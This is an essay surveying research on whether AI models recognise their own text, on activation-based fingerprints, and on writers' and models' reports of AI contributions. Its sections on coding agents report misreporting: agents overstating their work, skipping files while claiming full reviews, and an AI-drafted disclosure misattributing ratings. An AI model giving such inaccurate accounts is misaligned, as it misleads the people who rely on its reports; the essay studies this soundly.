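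For each length, only 100 of the 1,000 texts were a model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would score 90% without recognising anything. No model scored above this baseline. The average was 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, although longer texts should offer more clues.

Some models answered "yes" far too often. GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half of the texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for most of the long ones. The lowest score on the long texts was 11.4%, or 114 correct answers, which means that the model answered "yes" to at least 786 of the 900 texts it had not written.

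By contrast, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 almost never claimed to have written a text, even when they had. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". That policy is sensible, but it makes a "no" useless to a teacher, because the answer depends much more on which chatbot she asks than on who wrote the essay.

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to pick the author of each text from a list of all ten. They were right 10–11% of the time, about the same as guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked good writing with these families. In one case, GPT-5 credited a text to Claude because it contained the pattern "not merely X but Y". The text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any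 other model in the test.

Models can also misidentify themselves. GPT-5 sometimes called "gpt-5" a made-up name, because its training data predated its release. When the researchers asked GLM-4.5 who it was, it identified itself as Claude in half of the trials.

Models wrote all of the texts in the study, which leaves an important gap for teachers because it doesn't measure how often a chatbot would answer yes when asked whether it wrote an essay that a student wrote alone. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have deliberately trained their models not to recognise themselves, in which case the answers would understate what the models could do.

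### Pairs and single texts

Other researchers have reported that models can recognise their own writing, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions. In one, a model sees a pair of texts, one its own and one by a person or another model, and has to pick its own. In the other, it sees a single text and says whether it wrote it. According to the paper, earlier studies found reliable recognition with pairs, but performance fell sharply with single texts.

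Picking its own text from a pair is easier for a model than judging a single text, because one of the two must be its own. A model that tends to deny or claim authorship can't do so for both texts, so it only has to judge which looks more familiar. The task is easier still when a person wrote the other text. *AwarenessBench* has a model continue a 128-character opening, then pairs the result with a person's continuation of the same opening.

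Zhou and colleagues showed three small, openly available models one text at a time and asked each model whether it had written the text. Apparently, half the texts were the model's own. The models' average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%, no better than guessing.

| Task | Texts to tell apart | Score without any recognition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick own text from a pair | Own and one by a person or another model | 50% | Above chance in several earlier studies |
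| Yes or no, single text | Own and those from one other source at a time | About 50% | 39–49% on average for three small models |
| Yes or no, single text | Own and those of nine other models | 90%, by always answering "no" | 82% on short texts, 72% on long ones |
| Name the author from a list | Texts by ten models | 10% | 10–11% |

Bai and colleagues add that even the positive results were only slightly better than chance. In any case, a teacher has only one text. She could create a pair by having ChatGPT write an essay on the same question, but if ChatGPT then picked the new essay as its own, that wouldn't show who wrote the student's essay.

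### What the activations contain

A model can fail to recognise its own text when asked, even though its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, contain the information it needs. Zhou and colleagues found that activations had a different structure for the model's own texts than for texts by people or other models. They used this difference to decide who had written each text, then altered the activations so that the model gave the matching answer.

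This raised the three models' average accuracies to between 66% and 88%. One of them, Qwen3-8B, reached 99.5% when the other texts came from people, but only 66% when they came from a Llama model. The procedure shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model can report it, because a separate calculation produced the answer.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) found an even clearer signal in very short texts. They had four small open models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, and compared these summaries with human-written ones of the same articles. They averaged the activations from one layer of the model for each summary, then trained a simple classifier on the averages.

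Given only the summary, the classifier had an AUC of at least 0.98 for every model, where 1 is a perfect score. Perplexity, a measure based on the average surprisal of the words, worked almost as well when the model was also given the original request and article. Without them, it did no better than chance for the Llama models. This suggests that surprisal alone may not work on a student's essay, since the teacher rarely has the student's request.

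To read a model's activations, a person has to run it with access to its internal workings. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with an open model such as Llama. For ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, only the company or someone it gives access to could do it. Whoever does it would also need sample texts to train the classifier, and would have to know which model to check, because a student who used Claude won't leave ChatGPT's signal.

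It's also unclear how specific the signal is to each model. Ardoin and colleagues compared each unaltered model's summaries only with human ones, so their classifiers may partly recognise AI writing in general. Qwen's much weaker result against Llama texts also suggests this.

A company could make its models' text easier to recognise. Ardoin and colleagues shifted a model's activations in a chosen direction while it wrote, which left a hidden fingerprint that they could later recover. With Llama 3.1 8B, they could almost always tell which of two differently shifted copies had written a text. Detection became slightly worse when they ran human texts through a paraphrasing program, because the result could be mistaken for the model's own writing. A student's essay that another tool has reworded might cause the same kind of false alarm.

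In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five open models read their own and one another's replies to the same 20 prompts. Each model was more certain of the next word when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. The effect grew with model size and was essentially absent in the smallest models they tested. It was also absent before the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

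### Telling intended words from inserted ones

Two sets of experiments suggest that when someone asks a model whether it wrote a text, it doesn't use any signs of authorship in its activations. What it does instead seems to depend on the conversation.

Developers can write part of a model's reply and let the model continue as if the words were its own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the word "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply in a conversation where it made no sense. In the next turn, Claude described the word as an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the text before the inserted reply. This time, Claude accepted the word as intended.

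The conversation was the same both times, so Claude's answer must have depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared. In some sense, it was checking whether it had been about to say "bread". Lindsey stresses that this ability usually fails.

G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food, started its reply with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone had inserted those words. The model often detected the insertion. When they replaced its stored representation of the request with one from a request to describe haggis, the inserted words matched what the model seemed to have planned, and it stopped reporting the insertion. The same happened with the four other topics they tested this way, including sports and technology.

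They also tested whether these reports relied on the activations that track surprise and uncertainty. Changing only those activations did not change the verdict, but changing everything else reversed it. A model can therefore be measurably more certain when it reads its own text without using that signal to answer a question about where the text came from.

None of this helps a teacher who pastes an essay into a new chat, because the model has no earlier request or plan to compare the essay with. The experiments are more relevant to reports that a model makes while the conversation is still in its context, which the next section covers.

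### Models released in 2026

In May 2026, readers accused the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove", which *Granta* magazine had published as a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and many people mocked the magazine for this. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), the prize's organisers examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines. They concluded that the writers hadn't used AI, and Nazir won the overall prize.

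*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* argues that *Granta* was "just a few months early", which is partly true. The latest models are very good at telling human prose from AI prose. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written English texts. But "Did AI write this?" is a different question from "Did you write this?", and a model can answer the first well from general knowledge of how AI writes.

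The same study includes a test closer to self-recognition, with 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without a list to choose from. It named the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The models that were good at naming companies usually named an older model from the right company.

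This makes sense if a model learns to recognise styles from its training data. When it is trained, the web may contain plenty of text from its predecessors, but it can't contain any of its own. A current Claude model might therefore recognise that Claude wrote its essay but attribute it to the wrong version.

The best models had no advantage with their own company's writing. Fable 5.2 recognised 99.3% of texts by Anthropic's models but every text by OpenAI's and Google's. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also did slightly worse on their own company's texts than on the other two companies'. If they had a private way of recognising their own writing, we'd expect the opposite. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on OpenAI's texts, but it answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly everything.

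A confident "Claude wrote this" can also be wrong. When Fable 5.2 named Anthropic, it was right only 51% of the time, partly because it attributed nearly all the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. That figure would probably be higher for student essays, since 21 of the 34 models in the test came from smaller companies. But the test contained no human writing, and the prompt told the model that AI had written the text.

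### Essays that a model only edited

There seems to be no published test of whether a model can recognise, without seeing the conversation, that it edited a person's draft. The company-naming test used texts that models had written from scratch. Shan and colleagues found that AI editing has a much less consistent style than AI writing, so edited text would probably be harder to trace.

The closest evidence on 2026 models is about whether they detect any AI involvement. *Frontier models* includes 8,539 texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon recognised the prose as AI's in 81–83% of them, compared with 97–99% of fully AI-generated texts. Some of the misses are understandable, since the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of only 2% of the words.

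Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were common. When it used this argument on texts that combined human ideas with AI prose, its accuracy on the prose fell to 35%. If a student had a model polish an old essay, Opus 5.5 could mistake the polished prose for the student's own for the same reason.

The wording of the question matters most for judgements about ideas. When asked a bare question, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly credited AI with the ideas in 36% of the texts where a model had put a person's ideas into words. A longer prompt that defined the terms and required separate evidence about ideas and prose reduced this to about 3%. A teacher who types a quick question into a chatbot is therefore using a much worse test than the one behind the study's headline results, and is most likely to misjudge a student who came up with the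 ideas and used AI to phrase them.

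## Having a model report what it contributed

A *contribution report* is a model's statement of what it changed or supplied in a text. The model is better able to write one if asked at the end of the conversation in which it did the work, because the draft, the requests, its replies and the finished version are all in its input. It can then check what it did instead of guessing from the style. A writer could base a disclosure on the report, and a developer could build a chatbot that produces one automatically.

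How much to trust the report depends on what each sentence in it describes. A program can check "I changed ten words" by comparing the two texts, and anyone with the transcript can check "I suggested using volunteers" by looking for the message. But "I cut that sentence because it was off topic" describes how the model arrived at its reply. Neither the texts nor the transcript can confirm that, so a reader usually has to rely on the model's own account.

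### Listing the changes

Models have been bad at comparing two versions of a text. Song, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 pairs of German sentences, a learner's original and a corrected version, and asked it to explain each correction. It covered only 60% of the corrections, and about a third of the ones it listed were wrong. In one pair it reported that the word "Sie" had moved, when it hadn't. When the prompt included a hand-made list of the edits, GPT-4 covered 82% of the corrections and its precision rose from 68% to 86%.

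GPT-4 is long obsolete, and current models surely do better on a single sentence, but they may still be weak at spotting deletions. In *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), models received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The best F1 score was 87 for poems but only 40 for changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted stray lines into poems, the three models they tested found nearly all of them. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem because a writer needs to hear about even a single lost caveat. Fu and colleagues suspect that models have trouble with deletions because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores considerably.

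Moving text makes the job even harder. If both versions keep the same order, a model can find a deletion in one pass through them, but if paragraphs have moved, it may have to compare each passage with every other. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ten tasks where the number of comparisons grows this fast or faster. Its average score fell from 0.85 to 0.51 as the input grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On simpler tasks, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.79.

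So a program should compare the versions and give the model a list of the changes to describe. But as Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) explain in *Making Revisions Understandable*, a survey of research on revision, ordinary string matching can miss paraphrases and moved text, so a person or a model has to notice when a "deleted" sentence has only moved.

A changed claim needs its own entry in the report, even if the change is an improvement. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can summarise a document containing a false claim, such as 2+2=5. The model can write that a study confirmed 2+2=4, which misleads the reader about what the document claimed. Or it can keep the claim and add a separate note that the claim looks wrong. An editing model should do the second, or at least list the correction in its report.

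### What coding agents report

Most direct tests of whether change summaries match the changes come from programming. Coding agents edit files and run commands with little supervision, then describe the work to people who may never read the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, each with a description. Only 1.7% of the descriptions clearly failed to match the code, though the rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

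That 1.7% is probably too low, because the researchers' score relied on rough signs, such as whether a description mentioned tests when no test file had changed. It caught only 55% of the clear mismatches that people found in a sample. Among 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly wrong, the most common fault, in 45%, was claiming changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22% understated how much had changed, which is the error a teacher would worry about if a student's report mentioned only "light polishing".

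The result is much worse under a stricter test, in which a single false or unsupported claim counts against the whole report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the session records and found at least one such claim in 37% of them. The reports averaged nearly six checkable claims each.

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 13% misdescribed a measurement, an action or the result of a check. In one of these, an agent added four files to a list of six and reported a total of 14. The sample includes only problems that users noticed, so the proportions may not be typical, but they suggest that "the grammar is now correct throughout" deserves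 more suspicion than "I changed 'has' to 'have'".

A model's claim to have read everything deserves particular suspicion. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In 80% of those runs, it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This matters little for a student who pastes one essay into a chat, but a publisher who has an agent edit a book stored as thirty chapter files should check the log to see which files the agent opened.

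A model's admissions seem more reliable than its assurances. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs. The logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small and come from programming, but I expect "I added an argument" to be right more often than "I changed nothing of substance".

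### Did the suggestion change the answer?

Statements about influence are harder to check, because somebody has to find out what the model would have done without that influence. Zhou, Sang and colleagues did this for short factual questions in *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026). They gave each model a question along with a note from the user, who thought the answer was X but wasn't sure. The model had to answer, then add a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none".

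The researchers then asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer in at least three repeats or had originally rejected it. They left out cases where the answer came up twice, because these were unclear.

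A model's agreement with a user doesn't by itself show that the user influenced its answer. Suppose a user suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees. If the model answers "Canberra" all four times it is asked without the suggestion, the user changed its answer, and the model should report that. If the user suggests Canberra, and the model answers "Canberra" with or without the suggestion, it should report the user's influence as "none".

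The study scores models by *balanced accuracy*, which averages two success rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions the model credits + share of other suggestions it doesn't credit)

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because suggestions seldom changed the answers of strong models. Claude Opus 5.5 was asked 1,708 questions, each once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one, and the suggestion changed its answer in only 126 cases. A model that always wrote "none" would be right nearly every time, but its balanced accuracy would be ½ × (0 + 1), or 0.50, the same as guessing.

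Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The table shows four of them, with a small open model before and after training on the same questions.

| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited other suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
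| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Most of the models usually failed to mention a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini instead credited the user too often, almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference as when it had changed the answer.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own replies, with the last line of each replaced by the correct one. On a separate test of 105 questions, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The table's scores for the model, which rose from 0.53 to 0.79, allow a fairer comparison with the eleven frontier models because those models answered the same questions. After training, Qwen3-8B still scored well above all eleven.

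Careful prompting was no substitute for training. When the untrained Qwen3-8B was told to name only information that had changed its answer, its balanced accuracy was 0.51. Training it to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, which users in the study didn't see, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final line. A developer therefore has to test the report that users will read, because a model can mention an influence in its reasoning and omit it from the report.

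### From trivia to essays

A trivia question has one short answer, so it's easy to see whether removing a suggestion changes it. An essay involves hundreds of choices, and four versions written without the user's suggestion would differ from one another anyway. To test whether the suggestion changed the argument, someone would first have to decide what counts as the same argument. Zhou and colleagues name open-ended answers as a natural next test, so the scores don't measure how well models explain their editing.

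Writing will probably be harder, because a writer may supply notes, a draft, a style guide and three rounds of comments, some of which may conflict. Given just two conflicting pieces of information, the trained models had a balanced accuracy of 0.75–0.79. The kinds of information covered in training also mattered. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions got worse at crediting web search results, falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

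The study also looks at the user's influence on the model, while a teacher mostly wants to know about the model's influence on the user. It is relevant to a model's statements like "I took this argument from your notes" or "I would have suggested this anyway", but it gives no reason to doubt a word count that a program computed or a claim about the chat that a reader can look up.

### Co-author lines and saved sessions

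Programmers already use a very short contribution report. In Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, each saved set of changes is called a commit, and people can add a line to it naming a co-author. Some coding agents add this line themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, has named Claude as co-author by default.

The line takes no effort to add and stays with the commit, but it doesn't show how much the agent wrote. A commit in which the agent fixed one typo can carry the same line as one it wrote from scratch. People can also turn the line off or delete it, so its absence is only weak evidence that no agent was involved.

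The sessions that Yang and colleagues studied came from public projects whose developers chose to log and share their conversations with coding agents. Readers can use those logs to check an agent's summary against what it did. A writer could do the same by keeping the chat with the drafts, though few people would want to publish every conversation they had while writing.

### A wrong disclosure in a paper about invented memories

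Renze's *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (August 2026) shows how a detailed disclosure can still credit a person with a model's work. Renze examined a book of 366 daily entries about her own life. ChatGPT models had drafted the entries from a template, two sample days and a quotation for each day. The audit checked each day's main anecdote against her memoirs and other records, and could confirm only 12.

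A model also drafted most of the paper's prose. Agents based on Claude assigned all 366 of the audit's ratings, and Renze ruled on four critical points, but an earlier version of the paper's disclosure described the ratings as exclusively human work. An external review caught the error, and the paper now reports the error and its correction. The error mattered because the main result depends on those ratings.

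The paper doesn't establish whether the drafting model or Renze wrote the false sentence. But a different model had made the ratings about five weeks before the drafting model started work. The drafting model's conversation couldn't show who had assigned them, so it would have needed that information from Renze or her files. The same problem arises on a small scale whenever a writer uses one model for ideas and another for polishing, then asks the second to report on the whole text.

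Old records identified three ChatGPT models that had generated entries, but not which model wrote which day's entries. No log of the original audit session survived on Renze's computer. A truthful report has to leave blank any details that can't be recovered.

### A report on a short paragraph

Suppose the library columnist asks a model how the town could run the library more cheaply, and it suggests that volunteers could run the desk. She likes the idea and types this draft herself:

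> The library should stay open on Sundays. Schoolchildren use it most and the next library is nine miles away. Volunteers could run the desk. Sunday visits has fallen by a fifth, but closing would save very little.

She pastes it into the same chat and asks the model to correct the grammar and cut the paragraph to about 30 words. It returns:

> The library should stay open on Sundays. Schoolchildren use it most, and the next library is nine miles away. Volunteers could run the desk, so closing would save nothing.

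A full contribution report could look like this, with the check for each line beside it.

| Line | Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation requested | Correct the grammar and cut to about 30 words | Find the request in the chat |
| Computed change | 10 word edits ÷ 37 words = edit ratio 0.27; new words: "so", "nothing" | Run the comparison again on the saved texts |
| Claims removed | Sunday visits have fallen by a fifth | Look for each of the draft's claims in the final text |
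| Claims added or changed | Closing would save "nothing" instead of "very little", and the use of volunteers is now the reason | Look for each of the final claims in the draft |
| Ideas first raised by the model | Volunteers could run the desk | Find the first message that contains the idea |
| Not known to the model | Earlier drafts, other tools or chats, later edits, and where the writer got her other points | Ask the writer and look at the version history |

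The lines on claims and ideas cover different contributions. The columnist typed the sentence about the volunteers into her draft herself, so only the transcript shows that the idea came from the model. The model also changed "very little" to "nothing" without mentioning it, which can be seen only in the comparison.

She asked for a cut, so removing a sentence was within the request, but she should decide whether the falling visits should go. "Nothing" was outside the request and is probably false, since an open library has to pay for heating and lighting even if the desk staff are unpaid.

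### Checking the report

The comparison should use saved copies of both texts. If the model retypes the draft for the report, it may introduce small changes, and the edit ratio will then describe the wrong text. The program should also print the edits so readers can see which changes the ratio counts.

A second model can help check the lines on claims, especially if it gets precise questions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records under two sets of instructions. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when they simply asked it to find them, and 87% when they had it compare each claim with the evidence and look for known types of error. For the columnist, "Does the new version make any claim stronger than the draft did?" is a better question than "Is this report accurate?"

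The writer still has to read the claims the model added. In *Beyond the Chat* (2023), about 15% of documents people edited with a conversational AI tool contained a major factual error. A writer's approval shows that she accepted a claim, but she may not have checked it.

The report should quote the message where each idea first appeared, so that a reader can search for the exact words. The reader should also check the messages just before it, in case the writer hinted at the idea. CoTrace, which traces decisions through a conversation, can speed this up in a long chat. If the chat was so long that the program dropped or condensed its early messages, the model can't reliably report who raised an idea first, and someone should search the full log instead.

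I'd leave the model's reasons out of the report unless someone needs them, and then label them as its own unverified explanation. The counterfactual method can roughly test a reason. If the model attributes its use of "nothing" to the sentence about volunteers, the columnist could remove the volunteers from both the draft and the earlier chat, then repeat her request four times. If "nothing" appears in at most one of the four replies, the mention of volunteers probably led the model to use it. This works because she is checking for a single word. Testing why the model chose the tone of a whole column would be much harder.

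### Why a single percentage misleads

The columnist might prefer to write "AI contribution: 7%". That is correct as a measure of wording, because the model introduced only two of the final 29 words, but the edit ratio is 27%. The model also raised one of the final text's five points and strengthened another, so its share of the content could be 20% or, counting the strengthened point, 40%.

These figures don't contradict each other, because each counts something different, and averaging them would hide what each one measured. But a teacher who sees "7% AI" will probably react differently from one who sees "40% AI". No share of the final text can include the fall in Sunday visits, because that sentence is no longer there.

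A percentage that the model supplies without a calculation is worse, because nobody can tell what it measures. If a publisher's form requires one number, the columnist can give the edit ratio, label it as an edit ratio, and attach the lists of claims and ideas. An editor who reads "removed: Sunday visits have fallen by a fifth" in those lists can ask her to put the sentence back.

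## Relying on what writers say about their use of AI

Only the writer can supply some of the facts in a contribution report, such as which other tools she used and where her own points came from. She usually does this in a *disclosure*, a statement of how she used AI. A false disclosure can be a lie, but it can also be an honest mistake, because people are bad at remembering which ideas a chatbot gave them.

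### Forgetting whose idea it was

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this memory in 184 adults from the United States and Britain. Each participant got eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem they gave five ideas of one to three keywords, then explained each idea in one sentence. They worked alone on half of the ideas and half of the sentences. For the rest they used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini and had to paste in its text instead of typing their own.

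About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the sentence itself. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
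| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, people identified the source of the idea less accurately than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They remembered working on 97% of these items, but claimed the chatbot's idea as their own in about three out of five cases. They also made the opposite mistake, crediting the chatbot with their own idea about a third of the time when it had only written the sentence.

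Psychologists distinguish *item memory*, remembering that you came across something, from *source memory*, remembering where it came from. On the leading account, people infer a memory's source from details such as where they were or how much effort was involved, and rely on how familiar the memory feels when those details are too thin. Someone who has written a sentence about an idea remembers the effort of writing the sentence, and can probably mistake that for the effort of coming up with the idea.

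Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. They estimated that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised, and guessed for the rest.

For chatbot ideas they had written up themselves, people were about as sure when they were wrong as when they were right. Their certainty about these ideas averaged 80 out of 100, against 85 for work that was entirely their own. A student's certainty that the thesis was hers therefore adds almost no evidence that it was.

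The experiment may exaggerate the problem for essays. Participants produced 40 small ideas in about 75 minutes, and a student would probably find it easier to remember where the thesis of a single essay came from. The memory test also showed the sentences without the original keywords, which may have led people to judge an idea's source by the style of the sentence. But a writer rereading her finished essay is in much the same position, and a journal may want a disclosure months after the work, whereas the experiment tested memory after a week. People made the most mistakes when they had written the sentence themselves from a model's idea, and teachers worry about students writing essays that way.

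### Giving AI less credit than a colleague

Even a writer who remembers exactly what the model did may not think it worth mentioning. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something at work with a partner. They randomly described the partner as a colleague or as an AI system, then listed the same contributions for both and asked how much authorship credit each one deserved. These are the average verdicts on some of them:

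| The partner's contribution | If a colleague made it | If AI made it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Acknowledgement | No credit |
| Revising tone and style | Secondary author | Acknowledgement |
| Adding new ideas | Secondary author | Secondary author |
| Writing an equal share of the text | Equal author | Secondary author |
| Writing all of the text on request | Sole author | Primary author |

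The gap between the credit people gave AI and the credit they gave a colleague was smallest for new ideas, the contribution that would matter most to a teacher. AI received slightly less credit, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The scenarios were imaginary, and almost a third of the participants worked on generative AI, so the exact levels may not hold elsewhere. The participants' reasons are more informative. Some argued that the person starts the work, directs it and is responsible for it. Others valued a colleague's effort, which nobody attributed to the AI, or compared the AI to a spellchecker. These are sensible reasons for withholding credit from a model, but not for leaving its work out of a disclosure, because a reader may want to know that a model wrote half the text whether or not it deserves credit.

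People seem to confuse how much AI contributed with how much credit it deserves. Reviewing earlier research in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) report that writers are far less likely to disclose or credit AI than human collaborators. In a postcard experiment described by He and colleagues, people didn't regard themselves as the authors of AI-written text, yet were still less likely to declare the AI's help than another person's. A form with the question "Did AI make a substantial contribution?" encourages writers to discount AI's help in this way. Asking which paragraphs a model wrote or rewrote leaves less room for that.

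### What computer scientists disclose

In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found AI disclosures in 12,577 (64%) of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 1,290 (40%) of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. ICLR encouraged authors to write a separate section on AI use, while EMNLP also let them answer in a checklist, where answers tended to be shorter.

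Editing appeared in 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures and 81.4% of the EMNLP ones, while only about 2% in either group mentioned translation or using AI to generate a synthetic data set. Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose 21 uses of AI, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Synthetic data averaged 4.0, proposing hypotheses 3.5 and translation 3.3, while editing for readability scored below 2.5. Researchers therefore most often disclose the use that their colleagues consider least necessary to disclose. This doesn't necessarily mean they are hiding other uses, since far more people polish their English with AI than generate data with it.

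The survey respondents also considered disclosure about half a point more necessary when the author had checked the AI's work only loosely, and about half a point less necessary when the author had done most of the work and checked the output closely. Yet few disclosures would let a reader tell these cases apart. Although 71% of respondents wanted authors to take responsibility explicitly, authors did so in only 23% of the ICLR disclosures and 2% of the EMNLP ones.

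A three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It says that a language model refined the language but had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments, and that the authors take full responsibility. Shared authorship didn't account for the copies, and Pangram flagged the text as AI-generated. The statement includes everything the survey respondents wanted, and it may be true of all 95 papers, because many researchers use AI only for polishing. But authors who paste it in haven't described what they did, and a reader can't tell which of them checked that it was accurate.

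### How much use goes undisclosed

In most other fields, disclosures are far rarer. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing, or 0.1%. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, about a fortieth of their estimate for the share of AI text. About 70% of the 5,114 leading journals they examined had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. AI use grew as fast in those journals as in journals without a policy.

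Not all of the authors with no recorded disclosure broke a rule. He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. Publishers also increasingly exempt copy-editing from disclosure, according to Gray (2025) in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*.

The newest estimate of AI use is much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from ordinary words that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release. In December 2025, for example, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Call the observed share *q* and the predicted share *p*. Even if every abstract that a model had touched contained the word, the share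 of such abstracts would have to be at least

(*q* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 = 0.25

One common word thus gives a minimum of 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the calculation with large sets of words, which gives a higher minimum. For whole papers, it was 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025.

The method can't distinguish minor corrections from generated pages, and one edited passage is enough for a paper to count. It also assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, although some writers may have picked up words that models use often. Much of the use is probably help with English, since the 2025 estimate was 37% for mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. These are biomedical papers, so subtracting ICLR's 64% from the 89% wouldn't measure concealment. Still, no plausible correction would bring the 0.43% close to the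 real level of use.

Gray's figures suggest which uses of AI writers leave out of their disclosures. In one sample of published disclosures, about 80% of authors reported proofreading or editing and 3.5% reported generating text, a ratio of 23 to 1. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Springer Nature, 28% of researchers had used AI for editing and 8% for producing a draft, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people who have a model draft text are especially likely not to disclose it, or to call it editing. The researchers in that survey said they had left about half of all AI use undisclosed.

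### Whether to require disclosure

In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences must require detailed disclosures. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, came to see this as urgent while reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers in Kretschmer's pile, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six of these were obviously bad, but the others took more work to spot. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs were empty. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether a generated paper could get past human referees, and planned to train their model on the referees' comments.

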